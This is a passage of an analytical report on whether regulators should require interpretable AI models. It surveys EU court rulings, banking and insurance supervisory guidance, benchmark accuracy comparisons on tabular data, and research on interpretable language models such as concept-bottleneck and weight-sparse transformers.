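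A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022) left the directive in force but narrowed it. According to paragraph 194, the word "pre-determined" rules out "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review".

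Paragraph 195 gives the further reason that AI's opacity might make it "impossible to understand the reason why a given program" flagged someone. That person might then lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

Five out of six people whom the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, according to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the judges in the case. Searches for rare offenders tend to have this problem. Suppose 100 of 10 million passengers are serious criminals, and a program flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. That 0.1% is about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of the program's alarms are false. A readable program with the same error rates would raise just as many false alarms, but an officer could see what caused each one.

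The CJEU therefore also required a person to review every match, and gave that review priority over the program's result. The criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. The authorities must make sure a passenger can understand how the criteria and the program work, so she can decide whether to go to court.

### A black box that doesn't change

Both rulings bar models that change without review, but a model that never changes can still be opaque. Suppose a French housing office lets a neural network decide who gets a flat. If the network adjusts itself every night using the previous day's cases, the office can't lawfully rely on it alone. If the office trains the network in January, tests it and leaves it unchanged until the following January, the bar on self-revision doesn't apply, even though the network is just as hard to follow.

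A readable system can also be self-learning. If a points table recalculated its own points every night, anyone could still look up that day's points, but the table would be a self-learning system unless someone reviewed the changes.

| Model | A person reviews every change | The model changes itself without review |
|---|---|---|
| Points table | Allowed | Barred |
| Neural network | Not barred as self-learning, but may fail the duty to explain | Barred |

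The duty to explain is the main obstacle to using the fixed network. The housing office must be able to explain in detail to a refused family how the network treated their application. On a strict reading, no one could do this for a large network, so the French decision would rule one out. On a looser reading, a list of the main factors from a tool such as SHAP might be enough. The Council didn't choose between these readings.

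Lawyers disagree about how much the CJEU prohibited, because "capable of modifying without human intervention" could describe all machine learning or only one kind. Rotenberg (2022) takes the broad view that the court "drew a red line for machine learning techniques". Thönnes (2022) disagrees in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. He thinks the judgment bans only self-learning algorithms that can change their criteria without any human involvement, are too opaque for an effective remedy, or both. That would have included most AI software available in 2022, but he warns that security agencies could get around the ruling by choosing systems that mix human intervention with automatic learning.

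The legal scholar Janneke Gerards also finds paragraph 194 ambiguous. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), she compares approving an algorithm to taking a snapshot. The algorithm may work well when tested, but people's behaviour changes, and it soon becomes less useful if it can't adapt. If it keeps adapting, its users can easily lose track of how it works. She also doubts that the CJEU's preference for human judgement will prevent discrimination, because officers who draw up criteria from experience have stereotypes too.

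The narrow reading fits the words of paragraph 194 better, since a network that stays fixed until someone reviews it doesn't modify itself. But the reasoning in paragraph 195 applies to any opaque model. A police unit using a fixed network would struggle to show that a passenger could understand how it worked, so it might well lose in court even if the network wasn't a self-learning system.

Passengers have little chance of finding out whether the police comply. The CJEU requires police units to document their processing, and lets data protection officers and national authorities check the criteria. A passenger can examine the criteria only "in principle", and only after challenging a decision. Thönnes expected long disputes over national laws that conflicted with the judgment. He also couldn't find in the judgment the objective standards that officers are supposed to use when they review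 a match.

### Banks must justify complexity

The existing rule closest to a conditional mandate concerns banks' capital. A bank must hold enough of its own funds to absorb losses on its loans. With permission from its supervisor, it may use an internal model to estimate those losses. If the model is too optimistic, the bank will hold too little capital and may fail in a recession.

The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In June 2024, those banks used internal models to calculate about 60% of their credit risk, measured by the amounts that determine how much capital they must hold. When the ECB (2025) revised its guide to these models in July 2025, it added a section on machine learning, meant to ensure that models are "adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity".

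Paragraph 60 of the guide's current edition, ECB (2026), sets out the expectation that banks give reasons for the complexity of their models and "avoid unnecessarily complex modelling approaches". They should weigh complexity against any gain in performance, and may also count benefits to their objectives, risk management and the efficiency of their decisions.

Suppose a bank wants to replace a scorecard that scores 0.79 for accuracy with several hundred decision trees that score 0.80. Under the guide, the change would go through several checks:

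1. The developers explain why the trees are worth the added complexity. The more factors the trees use, the more justification they need.
2. The bank's validators, who work independently of the developers, assess whether the complexity is justified. They compare the trees with other approaches and test them on borrowers and years that the developers didn't use for training.
3. The bank asks the ECB for permission, because a move from a traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning generally counts as a material change.
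4. Once the trees are in use, the bank monitors how often staff override their ratings. The ECB treats frequent overrides as a strong reason to question the model's design, and its complexity in particular.

If the extra 0.01 disappears in the second step, the bank will find it hard to justify using the trees. If it remains, the bank's validators and the ECB have to decide whether it is enough, because the guide doesn't specify. Rudin's proposal left the same question open, but the guide requires an answer for each model.

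The guide is weaker than a conditional mandate in two ways. First, a bank could defend an opaque model that is no more accurate than a simple one by arguing that the opaque model makes decisions more efficient. Second, the guide explains how the ECB interprets existing law and can't add to that law. But a bank needs the ECB's permission to use an internal model, so it has a strong reason to follow the guide.

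Opaque models can also satisfy the guide's rules on explanation. EU banking law requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". When the link between a model's inputs and outputs isn't straightforward, the ECB expects banks to use explanation tools that show how much each input contributes, overall and in each prediction. Banks must document the tools' weaknesses, and their validators should review the tools at least once a year. American lenders had no such instructions for the tools they use to write refusal letters.

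The guide permits models that update themselves, whereas the French decision would bar such models from deciding alone. A bank must explain why it needs such a model, monitor it and prevent it from making material changes automatically. The guide is much clearer than the French requirement of "validation", because the bank must also watch for small changes that add up to a material one, so it can't avoid review by dividing up a large change.

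The capital rules protect depositors and the financial system rather than loan applicants. They can still affect applicants, because a bank is also expected to use its internal ratings when it approves credit.

### Exceptions for models that perform better

In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a bank's ratings inspire no confidence if they come from a "black box" that staff don't understand well. Some supervisors now worry that strict demands for explanation will keep useful models out of finance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, proposes a compromise.

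They suggest that supervisors could start by requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. A developer might have to run both models in a range of scenarios and show how much better the complex one did. This would be a comparison duty if the simple model were interpretable.

Their bolder suggestion is a waiver. A bank could use a complex model that falls short of the supervisor's standards for explanation if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. The bank would also need safeguards, which might include:

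- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results;
- closer human oversight and better control of the data;
- an automatic "circuit breaker" that stops the model in extreme conditions;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it develops a fault.

For capital calculations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing such models only for certain types of loan, or setting a higher floor under their results. A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if no one understands how the model works. For example, if the standard formula requires a bank to hold €100 million and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least €80 million, even if its model produced a figure of €50 million.

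The waiver would resolve close cases in favour of models that people can explain, because a gain of 0.01 with overlapping margins of error wouldn't be unambiguous. But it wouldn't require transparency by construction, because a black box with good enough explanation tools could meet the ordinary standard without a waiver.

The paper also reports an objection to rules like the EU's "plausible and intuitive" test. Dutch regulators have pointed out that AI sometimes produces estimates that seem wrong to a banker but turn out to be more accurate. A strict test would exclude such a model, and the bank would misjudge its risks. But it would also exclude models that had learned nonsense, and a supervisor can't always tell the two apart until loans start to default.

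Insurance supervisors have published a longer list of options. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. They could also use complex systems only with explanation tools such as SHAP or LIME, and consider a simpler model where the risks are high or those tools are inadequate. But the guidance also lets insurers rely on human oversight and other controls when a system is too complex to explain adequately, so an insurer could follow it and still use a black-box model.

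American guidance on model risk focused on whether banks tested and understood their models. In the 2011 version, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for independent validation and expected staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions. In a 2021 handbook, the Comptroller's office asked banks to determine whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use, but neither document prescribed a type of model.

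Regulators differ most on models that banks buy from outside companies. The 2011 American guidance let a bank that couldn't see inside a vendor's model rely more on testing how its outputs changed with its inputs, and on comparing its results with those of other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. Its 2022 standards require a bank to treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. That rule could exclude many black boxes, depending on what the central bank accepts as full understanding.

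### Open tools, paper ballots and fixed models

Idaho passed a law in 2019 on the tools that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law requires these tools to be transparent in the sense of being open. The public must be able to inspect, audit and test the data and records that developers used to build and test a tool. Defendants can review all the calculations behind their own scores, and nobody can use trade secrecy to withhold evidence about the tool in a criminal case.

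The law would prevent an Idaho court from using a secret formula like COMPAS before trial unless the company made it public, but not from using a neural network whose developer had published everything, no matter how hard the network was to understand.

Version 2.0 of the US guidelines for voting systems, which the Election Assistance Commission adopted in 2021, instead requires "software independence", meaning that an undetected error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. One way to comply is to have voters check a paper ballot that officials can later count by hand. Accredited laboratories test voting systems against the guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary at the federal level, though some states require certified systems.

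This design standard applies to the whole voting system. The counting software can be as complicated as its maker likes, because the paper record provides another way to determine the result. Rudin's exception for results that people can easily check rests on the same idea.

Engineers restrict learning systems where a failure could kill people. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, ranks functions on four levels by how much depends on them. Its 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three higher levels. Under the standard, a company that uses AI this way anyway should document its reasons and agree them with the safety assessor.

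The EU Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that have finished learning before the agency approves them. A neural network can qualify if its weights stay fixed, but the maker of a model that keeps learning in flight would have no agreed route to approval under the guidance. In November 2025 the agency followed up with formal proposals on AI trustworthiness, covering technical assurance, human factors and ethics.

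### What the rules restrict

| Rule | What it restricts | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French decision | Self-revising algorithms that decide alone for public bodies | The public body, then the courts | Changes that the public body controls and validates |
| Passenger ruling | Self-learning systems in police screening | Data protection officers, national authorities and courts | Probably systems whose changes people review |
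| ECB guide | Needless complexity in capital models | The bank's validators, then the ECB | Complexity that better performance or other benefits justify |
| Financial Stability Institute proposal | Models that fall short of standards for explanation | The bank and its supervisor | Clearly better models, with safeguards |
| Insurance guidance | Complex systems that insurers can't explain, as one option | The insurer and its supervisor | Human oversight and other controls |
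| Idaho law | Secrecy in pretrial tools | The public and the parties to a case | No trade-secret exception in criminal cases |
| US voting guidelines | Results that depend on software alone | Accredited laboratories | Any software, if people can detect its errors |
| IEC 61508 | AI that corrects faults, at the three higher safety levels | The safety assessor | Documented reasons that the assessor accepts |
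| EU aviation guidance | Models that keep learning after approval | The aviation agency | None within the guidance |

These rules all try to keep a person in a position to check the system, though none requires transparency by construction. The French, passenger and aviation rules limit unreviewed changes, so that the model in use is one somebody has examined. Idaho opens the model to outsiders, and the voting guidelines ensure the result can be checked without it.

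They also restrict properties that are easier to establish than interpretability. An inspector can compare two versions of a model to see whether it has changed, and a court can tell whether a company has handed over its code. Whether a model is simple enough to follow depends on the person and the subject. An architecture mandate could borrow the ECB's procedure, in which developers justify complexity, independent staff challenge their reasons and a supervisor decides. Its drafters would have to set the margin of accuracy themselves, because neither the ECB nor the Financial Stability Institute's paper gives a figure.

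## How much accuracy would be lost in decisions based on tabular data?

In consumer lending, a mandate might reduce accuracy very little. On public credit data, additive models, which people can read as a set of curves, score almost as well as the best black boxes. The loss is larger on some medical and commercial data. There is less evidence about very short models, the kind that fit on an index card.

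Rudin calls it a "myth" that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She says that when data have meaningful columns and are properly prepared, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. She reports that in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

### Three rules against 130 factors

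Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule list that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and past offences. An algorithm called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest sum of errors and size penalty, and on these data it took less than a minute to prove that no other list did better. According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS, with its 130-odd factors, have similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed arrests in Broward County. The short list's faults are also easy to see. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and a judge who reads the rules can see that and disregard the prediction.

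CORELS matching COMPAS is limited evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. It is a long formula that experts designed by hand. Testing whether complexity helps requires comparing short rules with models such as boosted trees or neural networks. Rudin cites two studies that did this for several definitions of re-arrest and several types of crime, and found the methods about equally accurate. However, both studies are older than the strongest models now available for tabular data.

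### An index card for home equity loans

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Entrants used credit histories from FICO to predict who would default. The organisers told them to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin told the Senate this was because the organisers didn't think anyone could make an accurate interpretable model. She said that by 2022 new algorithms had produced models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and small enough to fit on an index card.

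Her statement gives no scores, but a later benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets, including FICO's 10,459 records. For yes-or-no outcomes it used AUC, the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the seizure score. In lending, AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

On the FICO data, an additive model and boosted trees both scored 0.799, and the best result from any method was 0.801. A bank with these data would gain almost no accuracy by using a black box.

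The additive model would not fit on an index card, though, because it has a curve for each of about two dozen factors and can also have charts for pairs of factors. TabArena supports Rudin's general point about the FICO data, but it doesn't test her claim about index cards because it didn't include rule lists or points systems. The simplest model it included, logistic regression, scored 0.786.

### Why a simple model may be good enough

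Rudin and her colleagues attribute these results to chance in the outcomes being predicted. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and police will re-arrest 35 of them. Nothing in the files shows which 35. A model is most accurate if it predicts "no arrest" for all 100, and it will be wrong about 35. If a simple model already makes that prediction, a complicated one can't be more accurate.

When outcomes depend heavily on chance, many different models end up with almost the same error. Researchers call these near-equals the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model *f* of a given kind for which

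error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + θ

Here θ is a small margin, such as one percentage point. The more models fall within it, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, 500 of them simple, and the simple ones are as accurate as a random sample of the rest. If 1% of all models are within a small margin of the best model's accuracy, the chance that at least one simple model is among them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only one model in 10,000 is within the margin, the chance falls to about 5%. So a simple, accurate model is likely to exist only when many models are nearly as accurate as the best one.

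Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that models with nearly equal accuracy are common in criminal justice, healthcare and lending because the outcomes are noisy. Noise makes a flexible model more likely to learn chance patterns in past cases that don't recur. A developer who notices this will switch to a simpler type of model. A larger share of these simpler models is nearly as accurate as the best of them, so an even simpler one probably is too.

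This reasoning applies to models trained on real outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that a simple model trained to imitate an existing black box will generally be less accurate than the original, because the black box's outputs contain no noise. A bank that had to replace its model should therefore train the new one on repayment records rather than on the old model's scores.

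### What the theory leaves open

The theory holds only if at least one of the near-equals is simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that there probably is a simple one if the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones, but they admit this assumption is artificial. They also prove it under more natural conditions, in which small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error and every complex model has a simple one close to it. A developer can't check directly whether the near-equals include a simple model, because that depends on errors in future cases. But the researchers suggest that if several standard methods perform about equally well on the same data, there are probably many near-equals, and it is worth looking for a simple one.

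Even when the assumption holds, the theorem promises only approximate equality. With probability at least 1 − ε,

error of the best simple model on past cases ≤ lowest error of any complex model + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*n*)

where γ is the margin for counting as a near-equal and *n* is the number of past cases. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. If γ is one point, the simple model's error could be 2.2 points higher without contradicting the theorem. A bank and its regulator could easily be arguing over a smaller difference than that.

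The theory is also less informative about problems where chance plays a smaller role. Rudin accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that such problems may have fewer models with nearly equal accuracy.

There is a more general statistical objection to restricting a model's form. If the complex class contains all the simple models, the best complex model can't be worse than the best simple one. Simple models still win in practice when data are scarce, because a developer needs fewer past cases to find a good one. Here is an invented example:

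| | Lowest possible error | Error after learning from 1,000 cases | Error after learning from 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 21% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| Complex model | 20% | 23.0% | 20.1% |

More data removes most of the complex model's disadvantage but can't remove the simple model's. So a small hospital might lose no accuracy under a mandate that reduced a large lender's accuracy by almost a full percentage point.

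Published comparisons partly fit this pattern. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither additive models nor neural networks consistently performed better. Additive models were especially competitive on smaller datasets.

### What the benchmarks show

TabArena is a harder test because it gives every method a good chance to perform well. Erickson and colleagues picked 51 datasets by hand from 1,053, tried up to 200 settings for most methods, and combined the best versions. They ranked the methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. A basic random forest, another black box made of many decision trees, has a rating of 1,000.

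| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (RealMLP) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| Additive model (EBM) | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

The 240-point gap means boosted trees would beat the additive model on about 80% of datasets. Blending several versions may make an additive model harder to read. With one set of settings each, the additive model was rated 1,236 and boosted trees 1,450.

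Black boxes have improved since then. The newest are pretrained on many other tables. A bank can give such a model its past cases and a new applicant, and get a prediction without fitting a new formula. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) was the best model on TabArena without tuning in November 2025. In May 2026 the strongest version of *TabPFN-3* (2026) beat every model outside its own family by more than 200 Elo points. By September *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) had a rating of 1,866, second only to its own Thinking version. Elo ratings depend on which models take part, so this figure is not directly comparable with the additive model's 1,292, but the best black boxes have clearly increased their lead.

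Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so a model that was better by 0.001 on every dataset would look unbeatable, although no applicant would notice the difference. Scores on individual datasets are more useful to a legislature. This table gives TabArena's 2025 AUC scores for eight datasets.

| What the model predicts | Records | Logistic regression | Additive model | Boosted trees | Best of any method |
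|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home equity credit (FICO) | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Credit risk ("Give Me Some Credit") | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit risk (German records) | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Onset of diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetics | 71,518 | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.673 |
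| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 5,910 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |

The evidence that transparent models can match the accuracy of other models is strongest in consumer credit. On the three larger credit datasets, the additive model was within 0.004 of the best score. The gap was 0.009 on the German dataset, but with only 1,000 records, scores there varied by about 0.02 from one test to the next.

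Similar scores on these credit datasets don't show, however, that a lender with a thousand inputs would lose no accuracy by using an additive model. None of the datasets has more than 24 columns, while some lenders use hundreds or thousands of inputs. On a telecoms company's customer data with 213 columns, the additive model scored 0.833 and the best method 0.846.

On the medical datasets, the additive model came close to the best score for diabetes and fell slightly behind for readmission, but it did much worse at sorting pregnant women into three grades of risk. It gave the correct grade a typical probability of 57%, compared with 63% for boosted trees and 67% for the best pretrained model. A hospital would have good reason to resist an outright mandate for this task. The risk grade is not a later event, so it may involve less chance, which would fit the theory.

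The theory also fits a dataset on the sound made by aircraft wings, a physical measurement in which chance plays little part. The additive model's typical error was a third larger than that of boosted trees. But the theory doesn't fit the coupon data, which come from a paper on interpretable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote. Whether a driver accepts a coupon is a human choice and should be noisy, yet the additive model trailed by 0.045. Noisy outcomes therefore don't guarantee equal accuracy, and a regulator would need results for the particular decision.

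TabArena provides no evidence either way on bail and parole, because it left out tasks that raised obvious ethical concerns and includes no criminal-justice data. The case for equal accuracy in those decisions still rests on the Broward County data and the older studies that Rudin cites.

Rudin objects that benchmarks compare methods on a fixed dataset, whereas a team that can read its model may find mistakes in the data and gain more by correcting them, as hers did with New York's electrical grid. Erickson and colleagues agree that preparing the data better could raise scores and change the ranking. But a bank could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the result. A mandate would stop the bank from deploying the black box, so any accuracy it added would be lost.

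### When the world changes

TabArena divides each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. But a lender's applicants after a recession may differ a lot from earlier ones. To test models on unfamiliar cases, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, removed a region from the middle of each dataset, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing region. Their own additive model lost less accuracy than boosted trees on 18 of 22 datasets.

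That is encouraging for interpretable models, because a smooth curve may give a more sensible answer between known cases than a large collection of trees. But two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, and all 22 datasets involved predicting a quantity, such as a house price, rather than a yes-or-no outcome, such as default.

The same model did fairly well on ordinary tests, ranking 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and seventh of 32 at sorting cases into categories on a benchmark of 300 datasets. Its accuracy came partly from including a term for every pair of factors. With 23 factors, that means 253 charts for the pairs as well as 23 curves for the single factors. A person could look at any one of them, but few could keep them all in mind. Some of the changes that made additive models more accurate have therefore also made them harder to follow.

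People may not find simpler models easy to understand either. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understood different models in two areas of public policy, for example by asking them to anticipate a model's outputs and to say how well they thought they understood it. People could understand black boxes with explanations about as well as interpretable models, and extra information about a model sometimes confused them. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, which supports Rudin, but it found no general advantage for interpretable models. Before accepting a loss of accuracy in return for understanding, a legislature should check that the people who will use the model understand it.

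### Ten thousand more mistakes

A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 10,000 more mistakes in a million decisions. AUC doesn't convert directly into accuracy, so a gap of 0.01 in AUC may mean more or fewer than 10,000 extra mistakes, depending on where the bank sets its cut-off.

The cut-off also determines who suffers from mistakes. A strict lender refuses more people who would have repaid, which harms those applicants. A lenient one makes more bad loans. The lender loses money first, other customers may pay higher interest rates, and the borrowers end up with debts they can't repay. In bail decisions, one kind of mistake keeps someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, and the other releases someone who goes on to harm another person.

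An average doesn't show how evenly the mistakes are spread. The extra 10,000 might be spread across all million applicants, one in every hundred, or they might all fall on a group of 20,000 people with an unusual combination of circumstances, half of whom would get the wrong decision. Short models are prone to this because they leave out most factors and give the same result to people who differ only in those factors. A black box can also fail a small group, and the failure may be harder to find. A lender comparing two models should therefore report errors for different groups as well as the total.

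How much accuracy would be lost under a mandate depends on its wording. A conditional mandate with a margin of half a percentage point would let a bank keep its black box if a transparent model were less accurate by more than that, so the bank would lose at most 5,000 correct decisions in a million. An outright mandate would require the transparent model however large the gap.

The definition of "interpretable" could matter just as much. Suppose a regulator imposed an outright mandate on credit card lenders. If it accepted additive models, a lender would wrongly rank four more of every thousand pairs of defaulting and repaying customers in the credit card data above. If it accepted nothing more complicated than logistic regression, the lender would wrongly rank 43 more.

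## What would it cost to build a language model that people can read?

Nobody has built a large language model that a person can follow from input to output. Researchers have made parts of language models readable, with widely varying effects on performance and computing power. The company Guide Labs trained a model that chooses each word by adding up concepts, many of them named, and reports scores within about 10% of similar models. OpenAI researchers made small models whose inner workings people can trace in detail, but these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

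### Why an index card is too small

A credit file has perhaps two dozen columns, and each means something by itself. A language model works on raw text, which it splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). A points table with one score per token wouldn't be enough, because "late" should count against an applicant who writes "I paid late" and in favour of one who writes "I have never paid late". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table of all neighbouring pairs would need 10 billion entries, and it still wouldn't capture the effect of "never" on "late", because the two words aren't next to each other.

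Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and use context to revise that list over many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information between tokens, and units called neurons then process it. Billions of parameters, the numbers a computer adjusts during training, control these steps. Reading eight billion parameters at one per second would take about 250 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what they did together.

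The main reason to expect simple models to match complex ones is also weaker for language models. That reason applies when chance limits how well any model can predict, as when nobody can tell from a file which defendants police will re-arrest. Chance has little to do with which city is the capital of France or which bracket closes a line of code. A language model has to store a vast number of such facts and rules, and a short formula cannot hold them.

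### Deciding from named concepts

One solution is to let a network process the text freely and restrict only how it reaches its decision. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes the network score human-named concepts and base its decision on those scores alone. An insurer's model might first estimate how strongly an accident report suggests "ran a red light" or "wet road", then use a weighted sum of those estimates to decide who was liable. A claims handler could see which concept determined the decision.

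Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, tested a model of this general kind on insurance liability. Making it use human-defined features cut its classification performance by about 7%. People using it still worked faster and were more appropriately confident than people with no AI. The comparison doesn't show whether a black-box model would have helped them more.

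Early versions were hard to use on a large scale. One used GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text, which limited its tests to 250 texts from each dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) removed the need to run another language model on each new text and extended the method from sorting texts to writing them.

A bottleneck loses whatever its list of concepts leaves out. If a driver swerved to avoid a child and the list has no concept for that, the insurer's model can't take it into account. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a common reason for lower accuracy. A longer list helps, but someone has to write it and mark where each concept appears in the training text.

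### A vocabulary of 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs automated that work for Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model it released in February 2026. All the results below come from a paper by the company's own researchers, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

Steerling's developers had an existing language model attach about 500 million tags to passages from 6.6 million documents, and grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. Another network then marked which concepts appeared in 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Although the concept names are meant for people, opaque models did most of the labelling. In a small blind test, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. So the names make sense to people,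 though a good name doesn't prove that Steerling uses the concept in that sense.

Steerling turns text into lists of numbers through many layers, as other transformers do. Just before it chooses a word, it splits the current list into three parts. The first comes from the named concepts. The second comes from a much larger set of concepts that the model found for itself and nobody has named. The third is whatever remains. The score of each possible next word is then an exact sum:

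score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose a bank used such a model to read loan applications, and it was about to write "refuse". Here is how the score for that word might break down, with invented figures:

| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.8 |
| Self-employment | +0.6 |
| Polite tone | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | +0.9 |
| Remainder | +0.4 |
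| Total | 3.5 |

A loan officer could see that self-employment had counted against the applicant, and object. She wouldn't need a separate method such as SHAP to estimate how much it counted. But she couldn't see why the model found strong signs of missed payments in the application, because that happened in the earlier layers, which aren't readable. The readable part of Steerling contains only about 4% of its parameters, and Madsen and colleagues say they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

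They report that concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. By the same measure, concepts would account for 89% of the score in the table, although the named ones supply only 63%. A regulator would need the figure for named concepts alone. A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which is a problem for anyone inspecting the model.

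Steerling's users can turn a concept up or down without retraining the model. When the team subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The team fixed this by cancelling the concept's effect only on the words it made more likely. A bank that turned off its model's concept of self-employment would also need to check what else had changed.

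### What Steerling cost

On standard tests, Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training and also differed from Steerling in their data and design, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of interpretability alone.

For a cleaner comparison, the team trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Models with the layer performed slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow as the models got larger. That is encouraging, but the smallest models make the trend hard to interpret. The concept layer made up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, leaving little room for anything else. It takes up a smaller share of larger models, so they may seem to improve faster than they really do, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Steerling itself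 had a prediction error of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they had forecast from the small models.

Their figures for computing power also cover only training, not the labelling of 1.5 trillion tokens, though another developer could reuse the labels.

Steerling appears to be the largest language model trained this way from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their best models, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 has trillions of parameters, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026). That is more than a hundred times as many as Steerling. The concept layer would make up less than 1% of a model that large, so the layer's size is unlikely to be the obstacle. No one knows whether the small loss in performance would stay small at that scale.

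### Cutting most of the connections

A more ambitious approach is to make the earlier layers readable too. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to many others, so no one can trace a signal for long. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most connections have a weight of zero and therefore do nothing (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

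The models learned from Python code. The team gave them 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

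1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type, which tells the model how to close the quotation.

The team checked this by freezing every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value. The model could still do the task. When the team disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed.

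Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and their test confirmed this. Very long lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail. A safety inspector would want to find mistakes this way, by reading the model rather than by trying thousands of inputs.

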